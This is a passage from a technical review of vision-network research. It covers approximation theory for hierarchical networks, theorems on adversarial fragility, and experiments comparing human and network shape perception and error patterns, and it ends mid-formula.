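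Simple image features may also be enough to match early visual cortex well. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, compared trained and untrained versions of a small CNN on two fMRI datasets, including the human dataset that Kazemian's team used. With a fitted weighted sum, the trained version predicted V1 better in all eight people in that dataset. A simple map of each picture's brightness and contrast did better than either, with an average correlation of 0.417, against 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. Leutenegger had earlier reported an apparent advantage for untrained networks, which he now traced to how he had normalised the scans. That error does not affect fitted predictions like those of Kazemian's team, but the brightness map's result is relevant to them because it means that a network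 can predict V1 fairly well without representing anything about objects.

These scores measure how well a network's outputs track the brain's responses to ordinary photographs, not how robust the network is. Robust accuracy is measured on a classifier's decisions, and an untrained network doesn't make any. Kazemian's team did train a simple classifier on the outputs of their best untrained CNN, using Places365, a collection of labelled scenes. The classifier performed far worse than AlexNet, and a classifier that is often wrong on clean images cannot have high robust accuracy.

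Bonner hopes a better blueprint could make AI systems learn much faster. ScienceBlog suggests that training from such a start might also make them more robust, but the experiment tested neither idea. The untrained score is a poor guide to robustness. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that ordinary training made AlexNet only modestly better than random weights at predicting V1, whereas adversarial training improved its match to both V1 and V2 significantly more. Both networks had the same architecture, so no measurement of it before training could have shown which one would be robust.

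## Theory: what hierarchical structure guarantees

A stack of small filters assumes that large patterns consist of smaller ones. When this is true of the data, a deep network can need far fewer units and far fewer training examples than a shallow one. Both advantages apply to ordinary inputs. The theorems about adversarial perturbations cover much simpler networks and show that gradient descent can settle on a fragile classifier even when a robust one exists.

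### Approximating functions with a tree structure

A shallow network, one with a single hidden layer, can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely if it has enough units. But the number of units needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Mhaskar and Poggio (2016) argued in *Deep vs. shallow networks* that deep networks can avoid the curse when the target function is composed of simple functions.

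Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, use a function of eight inputs as their main example:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) ).

Each of the seven functions *h* takes only two inputs, and together they form a binary tree. Let *n* be the number of inputs and ε the largest error allowed anywhere in the input range. Let *m* measure smoothness, so that the functions have continuous derivatives of limited size up to order *m*. Then the following numbers of units are enough, up to constant factors:

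- shallow network: ε^(−*n*/*m*)
- deep network with the same tree: (*n* − 1) × ε^(−2/*m*)

With 8 inputs, *m* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs on the order of 0.1⁻⁴ = 10,000 units and the deep one 7 × 0.1⁻¹ = 70. Halving the permitted error multiplies the shallow network's count by 16 and the deep network's by 2. The gap widens quickly with more inputs. Suppose the correct output for a 27 by 27 image comes from combining the pixels in 3 by 3 blocks, then combining those results in 3 by 3 blocks, and so on until one number remains. With the same *m* and ε, the general version of the formula gives about 3 million units for the deep network and more than 10³⁶⁴ for the shallow one.

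The proof replaces each function in the tree with a small shallow network. Each of the *n* − 1 functions has two inputs, so its network needs only ε^(−2/*m*) units. Errors low in the tree pass upwards, but because each function is smooth, a small error in its inputs causes only a proportionally small error in its output. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, call this "good propagation of errors" and use it to derive theorems about deep networks from theorems about shallow ones.

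The guarantee holds only if the network's connections include the tree of the target function, though they may include others. The units must also respond smoothly, which ReLUs don't do at zero. A variant of the theorem covers ReLUs for functions whose output never changes by more than the input does. For eight inputs, this variant gives 700 units for the deep network and 100 million for the shallow one.

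The figures for shallow networks need more caution than those for deep networks. They are the best possible for smooth functions in general, but a shallow network might approximate a particular tree-structured function with fewer units. Poggio and colleagues therefore also list special cases in which mathematicians have proved an exponential gap between shallow and deep networks.

The advantage comes from locality at every level and doesn't depend on weight sharing, since the seven functions in the example can all be different. To check this, Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10, one with shared weights and one with separate filters at each position. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks of two and five layers.

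The theorem also has a consequence for robustness, because it limits the error at every possible input and not just on average. Let *P* be the approximating network and *x′* an altered version of an input *x*. Then

|*P*(*x′*) − *P*(*x*)| ≤ |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| + 2ε.

If the true function barely changes between *x* and *x′*, the network's output barely changes either. So where a stable, tree-structured rule exists, a deep network of moderate size can be about as stable as the rule. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

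### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies how many training examples a network needs, using artificial data with a fully controlled hierarchy. The data come from the Random Hierarchy Model, which works like a grammar with *n*_c classes and *L* levels, each level with its own vocabulary of *v* symbols. To make an example, a program picks a class and replaces it with a string of *s* symbols from the top vocabulary. It then replaces each symbol with *s* symbols from the next vocabulary down, until it reaches the bottom level, where the string has *d* = *s*^*L* symbols. The network receives only this final string and has to predict the class. In a photograph, the class might be "dog", the top symbols a head and a body, and the bottom symbols edges.

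Each class and each symbol has *m* interchangeable replacements, called synonyms, and the program picks one at random each time. Each task has its own replacement rules, drawn at random once and then kept fixed. No two symbols share a replacement, so every string has exactly one correct class.

Two formulas describe the size of the task:

- possible examples: *P*_max = *n*_c × *m*^((*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1))
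- training examples a deep CNN needs: *P*\* ≈ *n*_c × *m*^*L*

Here "needs" means that the network's error on new examples falls below a tenth of the error from random guessing. The second formula holds best when *m* is large.

For example, a task might have 8 classes, 8 symbols in each vocabulary, 8 synonyms for each symbol, strings of 2 symbols and a depth of 3. Each example is then a row of 2³ = 8 symbols. To produce it, the program chooses among 8 synonyms seven times: once at the top level, twice at the next and four times at the last. This gives 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible examples. A deep CNN needs about 8 × 8³ = 4,096 of them to get its error below 8.75 per cent. With a fourth level, there would be about 281 trillion possible examples, but the CNN would need only 32,768.

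This small number of examples is enough because synonyms can be detected statistically. Two strings that stand for the same higher symbol occur equally often with each class, while strings that stand for different symbols usually don't. In the worked case there are 64 possible pairs of symbols at the bottom level. Among 4,096 training examples, each pair appears about 64 times in a given place, or 8 times per class. Chance makes a count of 8 vary by about √8, or 35 per cent. By the group's estimate, the real differences between pairs that aren't synonyms are also about 35 per cent. Chance variation hides these differences when there are fewer examples, but they become clear as more are added. Setting the chance variation equal to the real differences for any *n*_c, *m* and *L* gives the formula for *P*\*.

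To check this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. The network stopped responding to the swaps at the same training set size at which it learned the task. They also constructed a version of the data in which every string occurred equally often with every class. On this version, deep CNNs did little better than guessing in most cases, even after training on over 90 per cent of all possible examples.

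Depth made the largest difference between networks. Two-layer fully connected networks, tested on two-level hierarchies, needed a sizeable share of all possible examples. Deep fully connected networks needed far fewer, although their design did not encode which symbols belonged together. CNNs whose filters matched the groups of symbols needed fewer still, by a factor of about *s*^*L*, which would be eight in the worked case.

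The group also tested CNNs in the "lazy" regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely change during training. Such a network can fit the labels, but it keeps its initial features. On two-level hierarchies, lazily trained CNNs still made errors on new examples after training on nearly all the possible data, even though their connections matched the hierarchy exactly. In this model, the convolutional layout reduces the data needed somewhat, but a network has to be deep and learn its features to benefit from the hierarchy.

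The Random Hierarchy Model can't show whether efficient learning leads to adversarial robustness, because it has no equivalent of an imperceptible change. Even the smallest possible change, replacing one symbol, often changes the correct class. In the worked case, 7 of the other 63 pairs are synonyms of the original, so the altered pair has a 1 in 9 chance of being a synonym. If it isn't, the same odds apply at the next level. A random replacement therefore changes the class with probability (8/9)³, or about 70 per cent.

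### Sparse hierarchies and small deformations

If a dog's ear moves by a few pixels in a photograph, the photograph still shows a dog. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) gives the Random Hierarchy Model this tolerance for small shifts by adding blanks. At every level of the resulting Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, each informative symbol shares a small block with *s*₀ blank ones and can occupy any position in the block. Moving the symbols within their blocks doesn't affect the class, just as slightly stretching or bending a picture doesn't change what it shows.

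The blanks make the task harder, and weight sharing now matters. Tomasini and Wyart compared CNNs with locally connected networks, which have the same local filters but separate weights at each position. Up to constants, the numbers of training examples needed are

- locally connected network: (*s*₀ + 1)^*L* × *n*_c × *m*^*L*
- CNN: (*s*₀ + 1)² × *n*_c × *m*^*L*

With one blank per symbol and three levels, the row in the worked case grows from 8 positions to 64. The blanks multiply the data requirement by 8 for the locally connected network and by 4 for the CNN. With five levels, the factors are 32 and 4. Each weight in a locally connected network always receives input from the same place, which is blank in most examples, whereas a shared weight is also trained on input from other places. Tomasini and Wyart could explain the first formula this way, but not the square in the second.

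Their main finding concerns when networks become insensitive to deformation. They measured a layer's sensitivity as

*D* = (average squared change in the layer's output when symbols move) / (average squared difference between its outputs for two examples).

A value of 0 means that moving the symbols has no effect. This measure and the corresponding one for synonyms both fell at the training set size at which the network learned the task. The pattern appeared in networks built to match the data, in the standard CNN designs VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, and even in fully connected networks. Tomasini and Wyart explain this by extending the counting argument. Every shifted or synonymous version of a higher symbol has the same statistical relation to the class, so training groups them all at once.

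Real images show part of this pattern. Among common architectures trained on CIFAR-10, those less sensitive to smooth deformations relative to random noise tend to make fewer errors. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) found that shallow fully connected networks can be poor at learning to ignore deformations, while CNNs are well suited to it. Researchers could not test the other half of the prediction on photographs at the time because they had no way to swap the "synonyms" in a picture. Tomasini and Wyart suggested that image generators might provide one.

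A network that is insensitive to typical deformations could still fail against a deliberate adversarial attack. Tomasini and Wyart state that they study generic perturbations, not worst-case ones, and the difference in effect can be very large. If a classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its *d* numbers, a perturbation aimed along the weights changes the score about √*d* times as much as a random perturbation of the same length typically does. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √*d* is about 388.

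### When gradient descent misses a robust network

Theorems about worst-case perturbations assume simpler data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) considers points in *d* dimensions that form *k* round clusters, where all points in a cluster share one of two labels. The cluster centres have length √*d* and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they are about √(2*d*) apart. The clusters are deliberately far apart because, if the two classes almost touched, no classifier could be robust and the training method would not be responsible for the failure.

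The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and training adjusts both layers. It can be of any width. The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and either of two common loss functions. It also assumes that training gets far enough to classify every training example correctly. Earlier theorems show what happens next. The weights keep growing, but the proportions between them settle towards a candidate solution of this problem:

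minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to *y*ᵢ Φ(θ; *x*ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*.

Here θ contains all the weights, Φ is the network's output and *y*ᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. As with the two-weight equation earlier, the optimiser tends towards small weights, but it may not find the smallest possible, because a candidate only has to satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a minimum.

Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every such candidate classifies new points well if the training set has somewhat more examples than there are clusters. They also proved that a perturbation much shorter than √*d* can flip any candidate's answer, although another network of the same type withstands perturbations of order √*d*. The perturbation depends only on the clusters, so an attacker can use it on many points and against any network trained this way.

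Making the network larger doesn't help in Frei's setting, because the result holds at any width. The hidden layer can represent a robust solution, but gradient flow doesn't converge to one. Earlier theorems had suggested that a network needs many more weights than training examples to fit the data smoothly, and that size might therefore be necessary for robustness, but it is not sufficient here.

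### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Li, Pan and colleagues identified what the fragile networks learn. They assumed exactly perpendicular cluster centres of length √*d*, random noise of variance 1 in every direction, and clusters divided roughly equally between the two classes. The network again has one hidden layer of ReLUs, but they trained only that layer, starting from small random weights. They analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, whereas Frei's theorem describes where training eventually leads.

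They proved that each hidden unit ends up with a nearly even average of the cluster centres, which they call features, whereas a robust network would give different clusters to different units. Perturbations of order √(*d*/*k*) can fool the averaging network, while the best networks withstand perturbations of order √*d*.

A numerical example shows why. Let *d* be 10,000 and *k* be 100, with 50 features for each class, and ignore the noise. Each centre then has length 100. A point at the centre of a positive cluster has one positive feature at full strength and the other 99 features at zero. Lowering all 50 positive features by 1 per cent of full strength and raising all 50 negative ones by the same amount moves each feature by a length of 1. Because the 100 directions are perpendicular, the total length of the change is √100 = 10. A network that adds up the features for each class then gets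 a total of 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 for the positive class and 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 for the negative class. Any further change in the same direction flips its answer.

Suppose instead that each feature has its own hidden unit, which responds only when the feature is above half strength. Changes of 1 per cent then have no effect. The attacker has to halve the one strong feature and raise a negative one to half strength, which takes a change of length √(50² + 50²), or about 71. Both networks classify ordinary points correctly, so clean accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

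Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns the separate features if it is trained to identify each input's cluster. Merging the cluster labels into the original two classes then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √*d*. Experiments on synthetic data, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also showed feature averaging, and finer labels improved robustness. They link this to part-based classifiers, which learn from labelled parts of objects. In their theorem, the benefit comes from the extra information in the labels, since the hidden layer could already represent the separate features without it.

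A change to the architecture can have the same effect. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) studied shallow networks trained by gradient flow on classes that divide into a total of *K* subclasses. With ReLUs, the hidden units tend to learn only the average direction of each class, and a perturbation of order 1/√*K* can fool the network. With a modified unit that they call a polynomial ReLU, they tend to learn the centre of each subclass, and the network withstands any perturbation up to a constant size. Min and Vidal use different units of length from Li and colleagues, but the ratio between the perturbation sizes that the robust and fragile networks can withstand is the same.

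A rough calculation suggests why the type of unit matters. A hidden unit whose weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features, also of length 1, responds to each feature with strength 0.1, for a total of 10. A unit with all its weight on one feature has a total response of only 1. If the responses are cubed, the first unit's total falls to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, while the second's is still 1. This calculation leaves out how the weights change during training, which a proof must account for.

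Min and Vidal also report that shallow networks with their modified units were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. Gradient masking could inflate these experimental results, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every perturbation up to the stated size.

### How much applies to photographs

Frei, Li and their colleagues used artificial data to refute the general claim that a network which generalises well must also be robust. The claim fails even when the classes are far apart and the network is large enough to be robust. They also show that the optimiser can be the cause. An experiment on photographs could hardly establish this, because nobody can write down the most robust classifier of photographs for comparison. For brain-like networks, this means that training may not select a robust solution even when the architecture can represent one.

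They are much less informative about how fragile a real image classifier will be, or why. Photographs don't form round, perpendicular clusters, and practical classifiers have many layers. Even the dimensions can be wrong. Frei and colleagues require

*k* × (*c* + 4σ√*d* ln *d* + 1) ≤ (*d* − 4σ√*d* ln *d* + 1) / 10,

where σ is the spread of each cluster in any direction and *c* measures how far the centres are from perpendicular. For a 224 by 224 colour image, *d* is 150,528. With σ = 1 and perfectly perpendicular centres, the left side is about 18,500 times *k* and the right side about 13,200, so the condition fails even for two clusters. With σ = 0.1 it allows eight. Constants in such proofs are often looser than necessary, and the real effect may extend further, but the theorem doesn't cover a thousand-category classifier as it stands.

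Cagnetta and colleagues applied their hierarchy model to photographs by using its formula to estimate how much data CIFAR-10 requires. With 10 classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. However, nobody has counted the synonyms or levels in a photograph, and because the formula raises the number of synonyms to the power of the number of levels, different guesses could make it fit a wide range of outcomes.

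Even together, the two groups of results don't show that hierarchy produces robustness. The theorems on worst-case perturbations use networks with one hidden layer and data without hierarchy, while the studies of hierarchical data measure average error and typical changes. Li and colleagues conjecture that feature averaging takes more complicated forms in practice, with a network merging many local, meaningful features into one that predicts the label but is easy to disturb. If so, a network with the right sequence of layers could still be fragile unless its training also kept the features separate.

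## Comparing how people and networks recognise objects

Nobody can write down the correct rule for classifying photographs, but people largely agree on the answers, so researchers can check whether a network reaches those answers the same way people do. The test images have to separate cues that usually appear together in ordinary photographs, such as a cat's outline and its fur, so that relying on different cues gives different answers.

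### The cue-conflict test

The best-known test image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. It comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made it with neural style transfer, a technique that repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another. A person or a network looks at the image and picks one of 16 categories. "Cat" counts as a decision by shape and "elephant" as a decision by texture. Testers discard any other answer and calculate

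shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

People scored about 96 per cent. ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, scored 22 per cent after ordinary training on ImageNet. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the network was clearly biased towards texture.

To test whether the architecture caused the preference for texture, the group trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet. In this copy of ImageNet, style transfer has given every image the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the label. The new network's shape bias was 81 per cent. A CNN's preference for texture is therefore at most a soft prior, which different training images can override.

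Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reached a similar conclusion with less artificial images in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Engineers usually train on random crops of each photograph, and a small crop can cut off an animal's outline while keeping much of its fur. When the group used larger crops and added some blur, noise and colour distortion, their networks classified images by shape more often than by texture. Changing the architecture or the training objective had much smaller effects. They could also recover an object's shape from the internal activity of networks that classified by texture, so these networks represented shape but made little use of it.

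Larger models and datasets narrowed the gap further. In 2023 Google researchers reported a shape bias of 87 per cent for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights.

### Does shape bias cause robustness?

The ImageNet-C results in Geirhos's 2019 paper are less clear than its subtitle, which states that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The mean corruption error, for which lower is better, was 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 77.3 for the one trained only on Stylized ImageNet, so the large increase in shape bias brought no overall gain. A third ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet together, did better, at 69.3.

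Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* Stylised training images make texture useless for predicting the label, but they also show the network a huge variety of surfaces. To separate these effects, the researchers trained networks on various combinations of natural images, stylised images and edge maps (line drawings computed from photographs). Edge maps emphasise shape without adding variety of style.

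Networks became highly robust to corruptions only when trained on stylised images, but their robustness did not clearly correlate with their shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the varied styles cause the robustness, and that shape bias is a by-product. This is strong evidence against using shape bias as a proxy for robustness to noise and blur. Some other aspect of human shape perception might still help, because shape bias is a crude measure of how well a network perceives shape.

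### Measuring each cue separately

Shape bias can be misleading, partly because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. The standard test has 1,200 images. A network that chose the shape on 480 of them, the texture on 320 and neither on the other 400 would have a shape bias of 480/800, or 60 per cent. A second network that chose the shape on 96 images and the texture on 4 would score 96 per cent, the same as people, although it recognised the shape in only 8 per cent of the images.

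The ratio can hide a large difference in ability even in less extreme cases. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in *PLOS ONE* in May 2026, tested five high-performing networks on computer-generated objects with misleading textures. When the images showed only an object's outer contour and no shading, the networks recognised the shape in 35 per cent of trials and the texture in 27 per cent. People recognised the shape in 87 per cent and the texture in 56 per cent. Shape's share of these totals is 56 per cent for the networks and 61 per cent for people, although people recognised the shape about two and a half times as often. The tasks differed somewhat, because the experimenters told people which cue to report and scored networks on the probability they gave each answer.

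*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) replaces the ratio with a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of parts. Each pair of images arranges the same pieces into two different objects, and a network gets credit only if it recognises both. Among 86 models, the best were transformers trained on unlabelled or captioned images. A CNN limited to small patches scored at chance.

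Burgert and colleagues (2025) went further in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and disputed the original finding. They suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time, rather than putting these cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy fell. For example, cutting an image into squares and shuffling them disrupts shape, while smoothing removes fine texture and leaves the main edges. By this measure, CNNs relied mostly on local shape (small pieces of contour), not on texture. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images relied more on texture.

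The two accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. Style transfer copies a texture's small edges, such as the wrinkles in an elephant's skin, so a network that relies on local contours could classify the image as an elephant in the cue-conflict test. On either account, the network makes too little use of the overall outline, and this is its biggest difference from people.

### Silhouettes, fragments and crosses

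Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, had already tested local and global shape separately. When they filled object silhouettes with textures from other objects, a CNN made some use of shape for manufactured objects but little or none for animals. When they rearranged the parts of the silhouettes but kept the local contours, people's accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the small details of the contour but kept the overall shape, people still recognised the objects easily, but the networks failed.

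In a later experiment, *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) disrupted animal silhouettes by flipping one half from left to right, which leaves nearly all of the contour intact. This made the animals harder to recognise for people but not for the networks. Baker and Elder tried several changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like, but none produced a humanlike sensitivity to the whole shape. They suggested that networks may need to learn a wider range of tasks than naming objects.

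A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 gave a similar result. A team led by Biyu He of the NYU Grossman School of Medicine, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small copies of objects filled the picture, which preserved their internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

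No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify an object. Models trained on both images and text came much closer to people's overall success rates, but they lost this advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily. Most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematode worms. All four are ImageNet categories, so networks trained on ImageNet have labels that fit a field of small crosses. The pictures resemble Navon's large letters made of small ones, and the networks responded to the small elements rather than the large form that people recognised.

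Deutschlandfunk (2026), the German public radio station, linked the result to self-driving cars, arguing that people fall back on rough silhouettes in fog or at dusk. The link is plausible, but Mummadi's experiments suggest caution. A network that recognised silhouettes better would not necessarily classify foggy images better, because corruptions such as fog also change contrast and fine detail in ways that a clean black silhouette does not.

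Scale appears to help networks with at least one kind of global shape. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (ICML 2025) broke objects' outlines into scattered fragments and showed them to 50 people and over a thousand models. People remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most models performed near chance. Only models trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy. This suggests that networks can learn to join up contours from enough data, though models trained on the largest datasets are usually also larger and trained with different methods.

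### Do networks make the same mistakes?

Two systems can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones. Let *A* be the share of images on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and *E* the share one would expect by chance from their accuracies. Then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

If a person and a network are each right on 80 per cent of the images, the agreement expected by chance, *E*, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 80 per cent of the images, κ is (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

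Geirhos and colleagues used this measure in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) to compare people with networks on 17 sets of distorted, stylised or sketched images. The best networks were by then more accurate than people on most sets, but they still made different mistakes. Training networks on far more images often made their mistakes more like people's.

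People in these experiments saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that the short exposure matters because the eye and the first stages of vision pass on little fine detail in that time. They slightly blurred the test images before giving them to networks trained on sharp ones. Their main test model was an OpenCLIP vision transformer trained on two billion captioned images.

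| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring gave OpenCLIP the same shape bias as people and the highest error consistency of any model in the table, without changing its weights. It also explains why Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier, was so human-like. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and doing the same to OpenCLIP's input reproduced most of Imagen's shape bias and exceeded its error consistency. The researchers had suspected that Imagen was human-like because it had learned to generate images.

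Wolff and colleagues also replaced the blur with a filter based on measurements of which patterns people can see at 200 milliseconds. This gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur, which supports their explanation. A fixed filter is a simple way to build the earliest part of the processing hierarchy into a classifier. Here it made the model's decisions more human-like but reduced its accuracy on the distorted images by six percentage points.

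A network must give up some accuracy to reach the highest possible error consistency with people on this benchmark. A network that makes no mistakes cannot share people's mistakes, so its error consistency is zero. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible value is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67 per cent. Above that accuracy, the maximum error consistency on these images falls as accuracy rises. A developer who wants a robust classifier and a scientist who wants a model of human vision should therefore not expect the same network to be best for both purposes.

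Blurring may also increase a network's measured shape bias without changing its preference between two clear cues. Blurring an image of a cat with elephant skin removes much of the skin's texture, so the network may rely on shape because little else remains. If the human eye removes the same detail during a 200-millisecond viewing, part of people's measured shape bias may have the same explanation.

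### Generative and discriminative training

Wolff's result shows that a model can score like a person without generative training, but it doesn't show whether such training makes a difference. Generative training teaches a network which images are likely, while discriminative training teaches it which label goes with an image. Earlier comparisons of the two usually involved models that also differed in architecture, size and data.

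Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed only the objective. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network does both jobs. The probability of an image *x* with label *y* splits into two parts:

log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*).

The first part is discriminative and the second generative. The network calculates both from its scores for the labels. Suppose it gives two labels scores of 5 and 1 for one image and 2 and −2 for another. The scores differ by 4 each time, so the first label gets a probability of 98 per cent for both images. The probability of the image itself is proportional to the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is about 151 for the first image and 7.5 for the second. This makes the first image about 20 times as likely as the second under the model. Ordinary classifier training does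 not use this difference.

Training maximised a mixture of the two parts,

α × *c* × log *p*(*x*) + (1 − α) × log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *c* keeps their effects on the weights at a similar scale. The group trained 11 versions, from purely discriminative (α = 0) to purely generative (α = 1), and compared them with people on six benchmarks. These included shape bias, error consistency, judgements of how glossy a surface looks, and the parts of an image that people find informative. The best match to people was never at either end, and was often near α = 0.5.

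The best version on each of the six benchmarks fell between the extremes of α, but this alone is weak evidence that α matters. If α made no difference and chance picked the best of the 11 versions each time, the same result would occur with probability (9/11)⁶, or about 30 per cent. The clustering of the best versions around the middle is more persuasive. Since the versions shared the same architecture and data, this pattern can be attributed to the objective, at least for the one family of CNNs that the group used.

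### Which categories networks confuse

People and networks also differ in the direction of their mistakes. A system might label 20 per cent of blurred cats as dogs but only 6 per cent of blurred dogs as cats, a difference of 14 percentage points. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) measured such differences for all 120 pairs of 16 categories, using about 83,000 human trials and 12 kinds of image distortion.

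People showed a difference in 71 per cent of the pairs, but the average size was only 0.042. Networks showed one in 54 per cent, with an average size of 0.141. People's mistakes are spread thinly over many categories, while a network under distortion tends to give the same few wrong answers, which vary with the type of distortion.

Training on distorted images changed the networks but did not make their mistakes human-like. Networks trained on one distortion averaged a difference of 0.030, and those trained on mixtures of noise averaged 0.025, both below the human value. But the differences still covered only 50 per cent of the pairs for the first group and 58 per cent for the second. Fifteen more modern systems, including vision transformers, also had narrower and stronger patterns of confusion than people.

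The evidence for a difference in size is stronger than the evidence for a difference in spread. To measure spread, Caglar and colleagues counted any difference between the two directions, however small. A system that makes few mistakes or faces few trials will have many pairs with no confusions in either direction, and these count as equal. Individual people had a narrower spread than the pooled data, which Caglar and colleagues attributed to the smaller number of trials. By contrast, the average size was between 0.024 and 0.043 for every individual, compared with 0.121 to 0.154 for the ordinary CNNs and one group of distortion-trained networks.

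Caglar and colleagues also asked whether these patterns of confusion predict how well a system copes as images get worse. In the real data, accuracy explained most of the apparent relationship. At equal accuracy, broad, weak confusions had an advantage only in simulations, so there is no direct evidence yet that giving a classifier human-like confusions would make it more robust.

### From behaviour to design

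In experiments like Baker's, the experimenter changes one property of an image and observes whether the network's answer changes. This can show which cues the network uses, but not which part of its design makes it use them, because the design stays the same throughout. Comparing many existing networks doesn't solve this, since they usually differ in several ways at once.

Very different changes can produce similar shape-bias scores, so the score alone does not reveal its cause. Training on Stylized ImageNet raised ResNet-50's score to 81 per cent, and training the same architecture with the kind of noise used for image generators raised it to 78 per cent. Wolff and colleagues got 80 per cent from an ordinary ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design, by blurring the test images. ViT-22B reached 87 per cent with a different architecture and far more data.

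There is still a serious argument that architecture is the main obstacle. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feedforward CNNs will remain biased towards texture whatever data they learn from, and that only new architectures can fix this. That is hard to reconcile with the cue-conflict test, where new training images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. The claim is more plausible for global shape, because Baker and Elder's networks stayed insensitive to the arrangement of parts when their training was changed, although changing their architecture did not help either.

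Settling the question requires training networks with different architectures on the same images, with the same objective and procedure, and then testing them on global shape, for example with silhouettes or anagrams. Hermann's group came closest to this comparison for cue conflict and found that architecture had a small effect. A similar comparison for robustness would also have to measure accuracy under corruptions and adversarial attack, since a network can become more human-like on tests of shape and cue conflict without becoming more robust.

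## Whether brain-like models are more robust: surveys and recordings

Tests such as shape bias compare people's answers with those of networks. Neuroscientists can also compare internal activity, by recording from a monkey's visual cortex and checking whether a network's units carry the same signals in response to the same pictures. If the networks that match the brain best were also the most robust, engineers would have a reason to copy the brain more closely.

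### How researchers score brain likeness

Researchers usually score a network with the kind of fitted weighted sum that Kazemian's team used on untrained networks. For each recorded neuron *n*, the prediction is

predicted response of *n* to image *x* = Σⱼ *w*ₙⱼ *a*ⱼ(*x*),

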